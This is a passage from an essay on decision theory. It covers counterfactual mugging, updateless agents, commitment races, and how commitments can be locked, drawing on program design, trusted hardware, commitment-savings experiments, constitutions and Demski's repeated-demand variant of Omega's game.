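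Kokotajlo doubted that the proposal would end commitment races, because agents could race to influence one another's awareness. One agent could commit to an outlandish threat its opponent had never imagined. The opponent would add such threats to its prior and might conclude that it should have planned to give in to them. Defenders answered that others gain only by making an open-minded agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start.

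That answer requires the agent to keep what it has just seen out of its new prior. If crazy predictors are rare and Alice puts p at 1/20, she will dare, so a normal predictor gains nothing by acting crazy. But if seeing the predictor dare persuades her to raise p above 1/10, she has updated on the dare, even though she believes she only corrected her prior. Any normal predictor could then beat her by daring. A bounded agent may find this mistake hard to avoid, because the threat it faces may be its only example of the possibility it is trying to assess.

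### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who has worked with Abram Demski on how updateless agents could learn, argues that the conflict has a more basic cause than awareness growth. An agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond better to its circumstances, but it also gives some control over that action to anyone who can foresee the response. A driver who dares only if she sees her opponent swerve will never crash, but an opponent who knows this will dare. If she instead dares regardless of what she sees, she can't be exploited this way, but she will crash into anyone who does the same.

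The same conflict arises with mathematical facts. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for money if the digit is odd. An agent that does not know the digit does best by adopting a policy of paying. If it works out the digit and acts on the answer, it refuses to pay when the digit is odd, so it gets nothing when the digit is even. Yet knowing the digit could be useful for other purposes.

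If an agent could foresee every use of a fact, it could treat each use separately. It could give the digit when a quiz show host asks for it and disregard it when dealing with Omega. A bounded agent does not know which situations it will meet or which facts will matter in them, so it has to rely on a rough judgement about whole classes of information.

Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid learning anything, because it can learn a fact and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and explained that the trade-off concerns whether the agent's actions should depend on the fact. The answer depends on the agent's prior, so no rule settles the question for every agent. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore adopt policies that clash, as the AI systems in Kokotajlo's example did.

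Soto argues that others could exploit an agent that learned everything first and then decided which information to use, because that decision would itself depend on the information. If the decision did not depend on the information, the agent would be updateless.

Many agents fall between the fully updateful and the fully updateless, acting on some kinds of information and disregarding the rest. Soto holds that each of these gives up some strategic advantage to use some information. He compares an agent that commits itself early to a gambler who stakes everything on favourable odds. Such gamblers can expect to win more on average than those who stake only part of their money, but they tend to go broke sooner. But an agent that always adapts to what others do may lose most of its resources to those that don't. Soto does not know which kind would do better in the long run.

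An open-minded agent is partially committed, since it acts on new possibilities but not on ordinary evidence. Soto regards open-mindedness as a promising form of partial commitment but does not think it removes the trade-off, though others working on the question disagree.

Macé and colleagues think an open-minded agent would want to become closed-minded only in certain circumstances. Open-mindedness might take too much computation, or the agent might expect it to lead to beliefs or preferences that it does not now endorse. Other agents might also treat it better if it had a fixed policy, perhaps because they could simulate such a policy more easily. A bounded agent in a commitment race could easily be in all of these circumstances. If it then locks in a policy, it can choose only from the possibilities it has thought of by then.

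## How a lock can fail, in programs and in people

An agent that wants to lock in a policy needs a way to do it. For a computer program, this can look trivial. Before every choice, the program looks up its situation in a table of promises. If it finds an entry, it follows that entry. Otherwise it runs its ordinary decision procedure. If someone has added an entry to pay when Omega asks for $100 after tails, the program will pay, even if its ordinary procedure is causal decision theory and would have refused.

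Settling a later choice in advance is coherent, since a program can do it with only a table and one if-statement. After tails, the program never reaches the code that would compare paying with refusing. Spohn's agent, which decides only once, works in much the same way.

A program can break its promise if the code that looks it up is faulty. Suppose the program has promised to pay blackmailers nothing, and its table records this as the number 0. In Python and some other languages, a carelessly written if-statement treats 0 as a missing entry. The program would then fall back on its ordinary procedure, which might pay. A programmer can easily fix this mistake, but some other weaknesses are harder to remove.

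### Guarding the check

A program that can rewrite its own code can delete the promise, or the if-statement that checks it. Adding a guard, a second piece of code that blocks changes to the first, doesn't solve this, because the guard is also code and needs its own guard. A finite program must eventually run out of guards. Two guards that protect each other also fail if the program can copy itself, edit both guards in the copy, and transfer control to the copy.

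The regress is less damaging than it looks, because the program consults its table before it does anything, including deleting code. If one entry forbids tampering with the table or the check, the program needs no further guard against its own choices, since it follows that entry without evaluating whether to delete the check.

The lock can still fail if something changes the program without going through the check. An owner, an intruder or a learning process can do this. Suppose the program adjusts itself after each success or failure, and keeping its promise costs it $100. The adjustments could gradually make it less likely to keep the promise, even though it never chose to break it.

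### Helpers and new cases

The check also has to recognise every act that would amount to breaking the promise. Once the program has learned that the coin landed tails, its table requires it to pay. But the table may not cover whether to start a second program, in which case the ordinary procedure decides, and that procedure favours keeping the $100. The second program isn't bound by the promise, so it can empty the bank account before the payment goes through or edit the first program's table. An infallible Omega would foresee this and give the agent nothing after heads.

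The programmer could forbid the agent to start any program that would undermine the promise. Enforcing this rule requires a check that works out what a new program will do, and no procedure can do that for every possible program. A cautious check would reject any program whose behaviour it could not establish, which would protect the promise but could deprive the agent of much useful help.

People can use helpers in the same way. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, describe a savings account in the Philippines that some customers could not draw on until they had saved an amount they had chosen. They point out that a customer could borrow the missing sum from a friend for five minutes, withdraw everything and repay the friend, but they found no evidence that anyone had done so.

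Even an agent with no helper has to settle which situations its promise covers. A program that looks for an exact match in a table will refuse to pay if the entry describes a fair coin and Omega used one that lands heads 49 per cent of the time. A more general entry, such as "pay any predictor of this kind", avoids that problem, but then something has to decide which predictors are of this kind.

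The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron raised this difficulty with the example of a drinker who gives her car keys to a friend and tells him not to return them that night. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025), a philosophy thesis on constitutions, discusses the example at length. Waldron objects that the arrangement works through the friend's judgement, so the drinker has not fully settled in advance what will happen. His objection is not about unreliability, since a mechanical lock can be unreliable too. He imagines that the drinker's child falls ill during the party, when everyone else is drunk or has no licence. A timed safe would keep the keys regardless, but a friend would have to decide what she would have wanted.

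Rothwell replies that a friend who keeps the keys is doing what the drinker asked. The result may be bad, and perhaps the drinker should have thought of that possibility beforehand, but her commitment worked. This is a fair defence of the friend, though it is less comforting to a bounded agent, which cannot foresee everything. Omega's return with another demand on the same coin flip could be something the agent did not foresee, if its promise mentions only "the $100".

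### What an unchangeable device can and cannot do

Engineers have built hardware that partly provides this kind of lock. It is called a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer where a program can run without the rest of the machine reading or altering it. According to *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025), such hardware is meant to keep data secret, prevent tampering with the code while it runs, and prove to outsiders which program is running.

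If an agent puts its table and check inside such a device, it can no longer delete them. The regress of guards then ends with a physical barrier its code cannot cross. The proof of which program is running also helps when others could not otherwise see a commitment. For example, a driver in a game of Chicken could show her opponent exactly what her car's software will do.

The device alone doesn't solve the problem of helpers or new cases. It will run a check that overlooks a helper, or a rule whose author never thought of No-mega. One way to deal with helpers is to lock up the money instead of the agent's choices. If the device controls the $100 and sends it to Omega after tails, the preferences of the agent and its helpers no longer matter. But the agent must know in advance what to hand over, so this works better for a known game than for a general policy of paying predictors.

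Such a device can also fail. Schlegel and Sun report that researchers have extracted information from these environments by observing the timing of memory operations and other side effects of computation. Isolation also doesn't keep a machine running. If Omega gets its money only when the device sends a payment, anyone who can switch the device off can prevent the payment.

Schlegel and Sun mainly want to use the hardware to make a credible commitment to forget. A buyer could inspect a secret, decide against buying it and then provably lose all memory of it. This suggests another kind of lock for an evidential agent, which refuses to pay Omega only because it knows that the coin landed tails. If the hardware received Omega's demand and had the agent decide whether to pay on tails without revealing the result, the agent would agree to pay. But it would refuse if even one stray copy of the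 result reached it by another route.

A program can therefore have a lock that its own later choices will not undo, if its author has closed off the indirect routes. An absolute lock would also have to survive faults, intruders and power cuts, and no physical device can guarantee that.

### Whether people can decide in advance

A person has no table that takes over before she starts to deliberate. Sceptics conclude that she cannot make tomorrow's decision today, because when tomorrow comes she must still decide whether to follow through, and her earlier resolution will be only one consideration. If people could settle such matters in advance, everyone who swore to do the dishes in the morning would do them. The toxin puzzle strengthens the sceptics' case, because a person who abandons the plan to drink the toxin has a good reason to and need not be lazy.

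The usual reply is that people often do things only because they decided to earlier. A cyclist who sets out to ride a hundred miles may feel like stopping at forty but carry on because of her decision that morning. Sceptics answer that she made the real decision at forty miles. They may be right, but her morning decision still made her more likely to finish, which makes it a commitment in the broad sense, though not a lock. People also sometimes fail to follow the decision theory they accept, and nobody infers from this that following one is impossible.

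The philosopher Jon Elster set a stricter standard in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). As Rothwell explains, Elster thought that people bind themselves when they make one decision in order to make a later one more likely. But the binding must be an act, not an omission, and it must be easier than making the later decision without help. It must also close off at least one old option and start some process in the outside world. A private resolution fails that last condition, and Elster thought that such "decisions to decide" usually have little effect.

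Elster's standard does not require making the unwanted act impossible. A smoker who tells her friends that she is giving up can still smoke, but she will hear sarcastic comments if she does. Elster thought changing the rewards in this way was among the most useful methods. Making the act physically impossible, for example by going on a long walk in the mountains without cigarettes, was usually impractical or too burdensome.

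### What happens when people buy locks

Economists have run experiments in which members of the public could choose an external lock. These experiments show how well a lock works when the person who chose it later wants to get out. They are about temptation, so they don't measure how many people would pay Omega.

Ashraf and colleagues worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client had picked. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so the restriction was its only distinctive feature, yet 202 clients (28.4 per cent) opened it. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more in the group offered the account than in a control group, a difference of 411 pesos (about $8) per client.

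Some of that increase may have come from the bank's sales visit. Another group received a visit that encouraged them to save but did not offer the new account. The difference in average savings between the two visited groups was not statistically significant, although clients offered the lock were about six percentage points more likely to increase their savings.

The account prevented clients from withdrawing money but did not require them to deposit any. Half of the accounts never grew beyond the opening deposit of 100 pesos. Of the 62 clients who had picked a target balance, only six reached it within the year. These savings plans failed even though the lock held, because it applied only to withdrawals.

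To allow for unforeseen hardship, the bank's contract let clients withdraw early if they produced a hospital bill, a death certificate for a relative or proof that they had moved away. After six months, nobody had used these exceptions. They leave less to the bank's judgement than Waldron's drinker leaves to her friend's, but they help only in emergencies that the bank thought to list.

Other contracts leave the forbidden act possible but make the person pay for it. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested one with smokers at the same bank. A smoker paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. Those who passed got their money back, and the bank gave the others' money to charity. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11 per cent) signed. On average they staked about 550 pesos, roughly a fifth of a month's income.

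Two-thirds of the smokers who signed failed the test and lost their deposits. The offer still did some good. A year after the start, when no money was at stake, Giné and colleagues gave a surprise test to everyone they could find. Smokers who had received the offer were between 3.4 and 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than those in the control group, of whom about 9 to 15 per cent had given up smoking. The surprise was important because smokers knew the date of the six-month test in advance, so they could pass it and recover their deposits by abstaining for a few days.

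In *When Commitment Fails*, John (2018) let people choose their own penalties. Half of the 913 low-income participants in the Philippines were offered a plan of regular deposits with a fine for falling behind, and about 27 per cent of that half accepted. By each person's chosen goal date, the offer had raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, compared with 148 pesos for an account that only restricted withdrawals.

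That average includes the roughly 55 per cent of clients who signed up but broke their contracts and paid fines of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most clients either stopped depositing right after opening the account or completed the plan. Defaults caused by illness or lost income would probably have been spread over the months. John suggests that many clients knew they had trouble saving but underestimated how much, and so chose fines that were too small to hold them to the plan. Clients who seemed to understand their weakness better were less likely to sign up, and those who did sign up chose larger fines.

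An agent preparing for Omega can work out how large a penalty it needs more easily than John's clients could, because they had to guess how strongly they would be tempted. The agent knows that refusing later would save it exactly $100, so any certain penalty above that amount will make it pay.

John also compared earlier experiments and found that in many of them fewer than half of the people who bought a commitment kept it. This problem does not arise if a contract removes an option completely. When people arrange for the bank to put their harvest earnings straight into a restricted account, for example, they have nothing left to do. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for an online course, which students could enter only if they had booked a study session. These students studied more regularly, whereas an earlier experiment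 that merely encouraged students to schedule their work had found no effect. The two experiments took place in different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to doubt that people who choose a lock have foreseen their own weakness. In an experiment, 1,248 members of an American gym could choose between $80 with no conditions and $80 that they would receive only if they went to the gym often enough over the next four weeks. Nobody could gain money by choosing the conditional payment, but 49 per cent chose it when the target was twelve visits. Members whom the researchers assigned to this contract made, on average, about 3.5 more visits over the four weeks than they otherwise would have.

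The researchers then offered the same members a contract that paid $80 if they went to the gym fewer than a set number of times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted, depending on the number. About half of those who had committed to going more also committed to going less, which makes no sense as a way to overcome laziness. Carrera and colleagues think that many people misjudged what the contracts were worth to them. Fewer members wanted a contract when the researchers told them how often people overestimate their future visits. The researchers estimate that the twelve-visit contract left those who chose it worse off by the equivalent of about $19 each, even allowing for the benefits of exercise.

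People also turn down locks that would help them. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with about 4,500 borrowers at pawnshops in Mexico City. Under the usual contract, borrowers can repay whenever they like within three months, but lose their gold and anything they have paid if they don't finish in time. Although 44 per cent of these loans end that way, borrowers put their own chance of getting their gold back at 92 per cent on average. The experiment tested a new contract that required monthly instalments and charged a 2 per cent fee for late ones.

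Only 11 per cent of borrowers chose instalments when given the choice. When the lender imposed them on a randomly selected group, defaults fell by 17.5 per cent and borrowing costs by 19 per cent. Borrowers who would have turned instalments down also saved money. DiTraglia and colleagues cannot be sure why so few chose them, but they suspect that overconfident borrowers did not expect to default and so saw no need for protection. An agent that wrongly believes it will pay Omega would have the same reason to turn down a lock.

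### Automatic retaliation

Organisations can have one group make a promise and another carry it out. For example, a government can pick officers for their readiness to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but they may still refuse when the attack is real. The government can also make retaliation automatic, so that no officer can refuse.

Bluffing about retaliation would be safer if it worked, but an enemy might test the bluff by capturing an official or staging a false attack. The better the enemy's tests are, the less a government can gain by bluffing. A leader might instead try to convince the enemy that he enjoys killing. That could make things worse, because an enemy that believed him would expect an unprovoked attack and have a reason to strike first. The commitment has to be both convincing and limited to retaliation.

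An automatic system still needs a rule for what counts as an attack. A faulty sensor or a single missile launched by mistake could set it off, and the lock would cause a catastrophe by working as designed. An officer who can question the alarm might prevent this, but might also hesitate during a real attack. Whoever runs the system in peacetime can usually dismantle it, so it does not bind a later government that no longer wants it.

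### Constitutions

People often describe a constitution as a society binding itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek compared it to Peter when sober binding Peter when drunk. In 1979, Elster tentatively suggested that voters might use regular elections to protect themselves against their own impulses. He also considered a proposal to hold elections at random intervals. Politicians tend to take unpopular measures just after an election, and they could not plan this if they did not know when the next one would be. Random timing is also one answer to the question of who guards the guardians, since nobody has to be trusted to choose the date.

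In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster called his earlier suggestion about elections a mistake. Rothwell traces the change to two doubts. One was whether constitutions can bind anybody. A person can give her keys to someone else, but a society has nobody outside it to hold them. International bodies such as the International Monetary Fund come closest, and even they can only raise the penalty for breaking a promise. A constitution cannot enforce itself, which is why James Madison, a framer of the American constitution, warned against relying on "parchment barriers".

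Without the power to amend its constitution, a society may be forced into disaster when circumstances change. But people may use that power in just the kind of crisis the constitution was meant to guard against. An open-minded agent faces the same conflict when it leaves its commitments open to revision.

Rothwell argues that Elster conceded too much. According to Rothwell, critics of constitutions have come to treat Ulysses's ropes as the model for all commitment, although Elster had counted the smoker's announcement to her friends as a commitment too. A commitment can constrain people without being impossible to break. That seems right, and it fits the broad sense of commitment. But it does not make a constitution a lock, because a legislature that needs a two-thirds majority to change a rule is more likely to keep the rule but can still repeal it.

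Elster also doubted whether a society that adopts a constitution is binding itself. Its founders mostly bind other people, many of them not yet born. An individual may have a part that plans for the long term and can claim to speak for the whole person, but Elster thought no group could claim to speak for a whole society. Society, he wrote, has "neither an ego nor an id". Rothwell accepts that constitutions bind people who never chose them, and that this is undemocratic, but denies that a commitment is real only if the people it binds chose it.

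This doubt also applies to Omega's game. Peter has a good case for binding himself while sober because he will think less clearly when drunk. But the agent that refuses to pay after tails is as clear-headed as it was before the toss, and it knows more. Its earlier self therefore cannot claim better judgement, only that a lock fitted before the toss was worth an expected $4,950.

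## Another demand on the same coin flip

Suppose an agent has paid Omega $100 after tails. A week later, Omega asks for another $100 and explains that this request is based on the same coin flip. Nesov ruled this out by making the deal unique. Abram Demski dropped that condition in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), a paper on updateless decision theory (UDT).

In Demski's story, the agent pays again because its prior still gives heads and tails a probability of one half each. In the third week, it asks how often Omega will return, and Omega says every week, forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have simulated what the agent would do after tails. It would then have visited every week with $10,000 for each week in which the simulated agent paid.

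A policy of paying n times costs $100n after tails and brings in $10,000n after heads. By the prior it is worth

0.5 × $10,000n − 0.5 × $100n = $4,950n.

A year of weekly payments is therefore worth $257,400, and fifty years are worth $12.87 million. Each refusal lowers the total by $4,950, so an updateless agent pays every time.

If the series never ends, this sum is infinite, so Demski assumes that the agent discounts later money. If a dollar next week is worth a fraction d of a dollar today, the policy of paying forever is worth $4,950/(1 − d). With d = 0.999, that is $4.95 million, and the agent's payments after tails have a present value of $100,000. Discounting shrinks each payment and its matching prize in the same proportion, so paying remains the better policy for any d.

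### Why willingness to pay fades

Demski assumes that the agent can afford $100 a week, but suspects that many readers will still begin to have doubts. In the first few weeks, the chance of heads may feel "very real". By the hundredth week, the agent will have paid $10,000, which is what Omega would have given it in a single week if the coin had landed heads. It may then feel foolish for having given up so much for a world that never existed.

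But one reader of the post saw nothing wrong with paying every week, and another imagined paying for the next fifty years and thought it was a good bet.

An agent that would pay in week 1 but not in week 100 has to explain what has changed. It already knew in week 1 that the coin had landed tails, and each payment has the same expected value. It could decide, as an updateful agent would, that the first payment was also a mistake. Or it could hold that an agent may act on its prior for a time but must eventually accept what it has learned, an idea Demski explores.

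The fading may come more from never seeing a prize than from the number of payments. An entry also titled *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a symmetric game in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays gains $9,900, and one that always refuses gets nothing.

If Omega repeated the symmetric game every week on the same coin flip, few people would tire of paying. But paying the $100 would cause nothing good, just as in Nesov's game, because the prize depends on what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

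### Fresh coins and old ones

A commenter beneath Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* thought that paying would seem much less strange in a repeated game. That is true if Omega tosses a new coin each week. Over a year, an agent that always pays can expect about 26 heads and 26 tails, for a net gain of about $257,400.

topynate, who would refuse a single demand, saw "a glimmer of hope" in the prospect of many more games. An agent that talks itself into keeping the $100 just this once will probably do so again next time, and will lose money over the series. So even after tails, it has some reason to distrust the argument for keeping the money. This reason disappears once the agent can see that no more tosses are coming.

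In Demski's series, the agent never has this reason to pay. Every later demand depends on a coin that has already landed tails, so paying now cannot protect any future winnings.

One reader of Demski's post observed that the agent also learns nothing new about the coin from the repeated demands, because they all concern the same toss. If Omega instead tossed a coin a hundred times and it landed tails every time, the agent could infer that the coin was probably biased.

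In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) examine a game in which the agent does receive extra evidence. Omega asks for $10 and would have given $100 if the coin had landed the other way. The coin is biased, and the agent initially thinks every degree of bias is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, the agent watches some practice tosses.

Whether the agent should pay depends on how Omega predicts. Suppose Omega considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular practice tosses. The agent should then use them to estimate the coin's bias, and pay if the result that leads Omega to ask has a probability below 10/11. If Omega asks after tails and eight practice tosses all land tails, the estimated probability of tails on the next toss is 9/10, so the agent pays. If ten practice tosses all land tails, the estimate is 11/12, so the agent refuses.

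Omega might instead award the prize with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen. The agent should then ignore the practice tosses and treat the coin as fair. An updateless agent therefore uses this evidence only if Omega's prediction also depends on it. Demski's weekly series provides no such evidence, because the only toss the agent hears about is the one that decides whether Omega asks or pays.

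### A digit of π instead of a coin

For readers who would still pay every week, Demski replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. Omega uses the same digit every week. It asks for $100 if the digit is 1 and would have paid $10,000 if it were 0. An agent that has not worked out the digit gives each value a probability of one half, so paying n times again has an expected value of $4,950n. Demski calls this a counterlogical mugging.

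We can easily imagine the same coin landing heads, but no digit of π could have been different. After Omega reveals that the digit is 1, the agent is paying for the sake of a mathematically impossible world. One reader of the post leaned towards paying every demand based on a coin and none based on a digit. The difference is less clear before the agent knows the digit, because either value is possible as far as it can tell.

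The agent may also work out the digit for itself. Suppose its computers would have reached the digit after 150 weeks even if Omega had never appeared. If Omega had made its first offer after that, the agent would already have known it was on the losing side. A reader suggested that the agent might therefore stop paying after week 150, when it would have found out anyway.

This would limit the agent's loss to $15,000. A private coin toss offers no similar stopping point, because the agent would never have learned the result without Omega. But under the agent's first-week prior, stopping after 150 weeks gives up an expected $4,950 for each later week, so the agent would need some further reason to abandon that prior.

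Omega's prediction is also harder to define for a digit than for a coin. With a coin, Omega can run a copy of the agent and tell it that the coin landed tails. If the digit is really 0 and Omega tells a copy that it is 1, a copy with enough computing power can find out that this is false. It will then realise that it is part of a prediction and have an ordinary reason to pay. The real agent would not have this reason, because it would find that Omega had told the truth. To find out what the agent would do if the digit were 1, Omega would also have to make the copy calculate the digit incorrectly, which raises the same unsolved problem as functional decision theory.

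### Three kinds of repeated demand

An agent considering another demand needs to know what Omega would have paid for it after heads. The three games below illustrate this. In each, an honest Omega tosses a fair coin and, after tails, asks for $10 at a time.

In one game, every demand has its own prize. Paying is the better policy whenever the prize is more than $10. If the prize is $100, a policy of paying adds an expected 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 per demand. The agent should pay however many times Omega returns, as in Demski's weekly series.

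In another game, Omega offers one prize of $10,000 for the whole series. It would have paid this after heads only to an agent that would meet all n demands after tails. The policy of paying them all is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $10n = $5,000 − $5n.

The agent should pay only if n is below 1,000. By the prior, a policy of paying every demand is worth $4,500 if n is 100 and −$2,500 if n is 1,500. Paying some of the demands and then stopping is always worse than refusing from the start, because an agent that would stop after k payments gets no prize after heads and loses $10 per payment after tails. Its policy is therefore worth −$5 times k.

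In the remaining game, Omega makes an extra demand and explains that it would not have paid anything in return if the coin had landed heads. Paying has an expected value of −$5 under the prior, so even an updateless agent refuses.

A commenter on Nesov's post illustrated these differences with an everyday story. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, one of which will win $10,000. A man is out when the seller calls, so his neighbour buys one for him. It loses, and the neighbour asks for his $100 back. The readers who answered thought the man should repay him, though one pointed out that it matters that the two will remain neighbours.

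Suppose the neighbour had bought five tickets with the same losing number, each of which could have won its own $10,000. He could reasonably ask for $500. But if he had bought one ticket and came back a week later to ask for another $100, the man would owe him nothing.

A crude lock that makes the agent "pay Omega" applies to all these cases alike, so the agent pays even when there is no prize or when a single prize requires more than a thousand payments. Suppose the agent adopts this lock for Nesov's original game, where it is worth $4,950. Every extra $10 demand without a prize reduces that value by $5. After 990 such demands the lock is worth nothing, and with any more the agent would have done better without it.

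To guard against impostors, Nesov proposed binding oneself to pay only in exactly the situation he described. An agent with that lock ignores worthless demands, but it also refuses Demski's second demand, even though a policy of paying it would add another $4,950 in expected value under the prior. To handle all these cases, the lock needs a rule such as "pay if paying improves the policy by the prior". A short list of promises is then not enough, because the agent has to calculate whether each demand meets the condition, and a bounded agent may make mistakes.

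### A lock that can fail at every demand

Against a single demand, a lock that works 99 times in 100 keeps 99 per cent of the value of a perfect one.

A small chance of failure does much more damage if one prize depends on a whole series of payments. Suppose the lock holds at each $10 demand with probability 0.99, and that once it breaks, the agent never pays again. After heads, Omega awards the $10,000 with probability 0.99ⁿ, the chance that the agent would have made all n payments.

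After tails, the agent makes its first payment with probability 0.99, its second with probability 0.99², and so on. The expected number of payments is the sum of these probabilities, which is 99(1 − 0.99ⁿ). The value of the lock in dollars is therefore

0.5 × 10,000 × 0.99ⁿ − 0.5 × 10 × 99(1 − 0.99ⁿ) = 5,495 × 0.99ⁿ − 495.

| Number of demands | Chance that the leaky lock holds throughout | Value of a perfect lock | Value of the leaky lock |
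|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | $4,995 | $4,945 |
| 10 | 90% | $4,950 | $4,475 |
| 100 | 37% | $4,500 | $1,516 |
| 240 | 9% | $3,800 | −$2 |
| 500 | 0.7% | $2,500 | −$459 |

If the series has 240 or more demands, the agent would do better to refuse from the start than to rely on this lock. With 500 demands, it will almost certainly pay for a while and then stop, having gained nothing by paying. Its expected loss never exceeds $495, because it makes at most 99 payments on average, however long the series is.

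Assuming that the lock never recovers doesn't make it look worse than it is, because after one missed payment the agent no longer qualifies for the prize and any later payment would be wasted.

A more reliable lock helps a great deal. A lock that holds with probability 0.999 at each of 500 demands is worth about $1,066. The break-even probability is about 0.9975, so 500 payments are worth attempting only if the lock fails less than about once in 400 demands.

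A leak does less harm in Demski's weekly series, because each payment the agent makes before the lock breaks still has its own prize. Under the prior, a lock that holds with probability 0.99 each week has positive value for a series of any length, but that value levels off at about $490,000. A perfect lock reaches that value after 99 weeks and keeps gaining value each week.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has no lock and intends to follow the best policy, but makes a mistake on one demand in a hundred. Demski and colleagues leave out this kind of failure. In their mathematical treatment of agents that can modify themselves, every self-modification is certain to work.

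### Whether repetition changes the problem

Some readers doubted that Demski's series adds anything to Nesov's game. One thought it resembled a single visit in which Omega asks for a recurring payment. Before the toss, an agent would value the two arrangements equally. After tails, they differ if the agent can set up the recurring payment as a standing order with its bank that it cannot cancel. It then has to be willing to pay only once, when it signs the order, whereas in Demski's series it has to be willing every week. This makes no difference to an agent that never wavers, but one that might waver could easily sign the order and yet, in Demski's series, fail to make a hundred separate payments.

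Another reader asked why Demski did not just raise the stakes of a single demand. If every dollar has the same value, a hundred demands for $100 are equivalent to one demand for $10,000 with a prize of $1 million. Judged by the prior, agreeing to pay is worth $495,000 in either case. So someone who would refuse the hundredth payment because the total has grown too large should also refuse a single demand if it is large enough.

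The size of the total can matter even to an agent that ignores the result of the toss. Someone with $20,000 in savings and no income would be penniless after 200 weeks, and losing the last $100 would hurt much more than losing the first. They might have decided before the toss to pay for only fifty weeks. They would then stop because of that decision, not because the coin had landed tails. Demski avoids this complication by assuming that the agent can afford to pay, but also sketches a form of bargaining between possible worlds under which the agent would meet only some of the demands.

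### Doubts about Omega

The reader who was willing to pay for fifty years cautioned that someone who doesn't mention future payments in advance may not be honest about anything else. Nesov stipulates that Omega is honest, but a real agent would have to judge that from the evidence, and repeated surprise demands look like a swindle.

Suppose a swindler always says that the coin landed tails and never pays anyone. Let g be the probability that the visitor is the real Omega. A policy of paying $100 is worth $4,950 against the real Omega and −$100 against a swindler, so it is the better policy if

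4,950g > 100(1 − g),

which is true whenever g is above about 2 per cent. In a weekly series where each payment has its own prize, the agent can therefore be very suspicious and still have reason to pay.

The agent needs more confidence that it is facing the real Omega if one prize depends on many payments. With 500 demands for $10, paying them all is worth $2,500 against the real Omega and −$5,000 against a swindler. The agent should pay only if g, its probability that Omega is real, is above two-thirds.

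An updateless agent can treat the surprise as evidence about who is asking, just as the program in Wei Dai's example uses the balls already drawn to forecast the next one. Suppose the agent thinks the visitor is equally likely to be Omega or a swindler, and that Omega would return unannounced one time in a hundred and a swindler nine times in ten. Paying the first demand is worth 0.5 × $4,950 − 0.5 × $100 = $2,425. Also paying the second would add 0.5 × 0.01 × $4,950, or about $25, but lose 0.5 × 0.9 × $100 = $45, so the agent should pay the first demand and refuse the second.

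### What the four positions recommend

Advocates of self-modification want the agent to decide before the toss how it will treat every demand in the series. This works if the agent knows that Omega may return. If it has prepared for only one demand, it cannot correct the omission between visits, because by then it knows that the coin landed tails and expects that rewriting itself to pay again would only cost it $100 a week.

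An agent that has rewritten itself also has a week between visits in which it could undo the change. topynate asked whether someone who had altered their brain to find paying rewarding would reverse the alteration on hearing that the coin had landed tails, and thought that a properly designed reward would leave them with no wish to. In a weekly series, the reward would have to keep working and the agent would have to keep wanting it.

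On the view that an agent without a lock should refuse, Demski's series presents no new difficulty. The agent keeps its $100 every week, and after fifty years it is $260,000 richer than an agent in the same world that always paid. Calculated from the prior, the expected cost of its policy is $12.87 million, which defenders of this view attribute to the agent's inability to bind itself. They can add that, unlike Eve with Satan's Apple, the agent has not actually harmed itself by refusing.

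Defenders of resolute choice disagree about the series. McClennen's agent pays every week if it heard about the whole series before the toss and planned to pay. If it planned only one payment, it has no plan to follow in the second week. By Gauthier's test, an agent should refuse even the first demand.

An updateless agent does not need to have planned for Omega's return. It can work out then what it would have wanted to do about a second demand, and it pays. If it had never imagined a second demand, though, it first has to decide what probability it should have given to one.

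Under the proposal by Macé and colleagues, an agent that had never thought of a second demand reconsiders its policy when Omega returns. It adds the weekly series to its prior, but the coin in that prior is still fair, so it pays every demand that has its own prize and refuses the rest. Being open-minded in this sense therefore does not release the agent from paying Omega every week forever.

This kind of open-mindedness could also be expensive if Omega is honest but doesn't reveal everything at once. Suppose a $10,000 prize depends on a series of $10 payments, and Omega at first mentions only 900 of them. Paying all 900 has an expected value of $500 under the prior, so the agent pays $9,000. Omega then reveals that the prize also depended on another 900 payments.

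Under the procedure Macé and colleagues describe, the agent now compares only the policies consistent with what it has already done. By the prior, stopping is worth −$4,500, because the first 900 payments would have earned no prize. Making all 1,800 payments is worth $5,000 − $9,000 = −$4,000, so the agent continues. If Omega then reveals another 900 payments, stopping is worth −$9,000 and continuing is worth −$8,500, so the agent continues again. Omega could repeat this indefinitely, although an agent that had known about 1,800 payments from the start would have refused to make any.

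The agent can protect itself by allowing for further surprises. Each new batch of 900 payments has an expected cost of $4,500 under the prior, while the prize is worth $5,000 if that batch is the last. After the first surprise, the agent should therefore continue only if it is more than 90 per cent sure that Omega has mentioned every payment.

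## Whether to go on acting on one's starting beliefs

An updateless agent keeps paying Omega every week because it never revises its prior, so its policy can be no better than that prior. In a thought experiment, the prior is given: the coin is fair, Omega is honest, and there is nothing else to consider. A real agent has to learn what situation it is in, and *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that an updateless agent may never do so.

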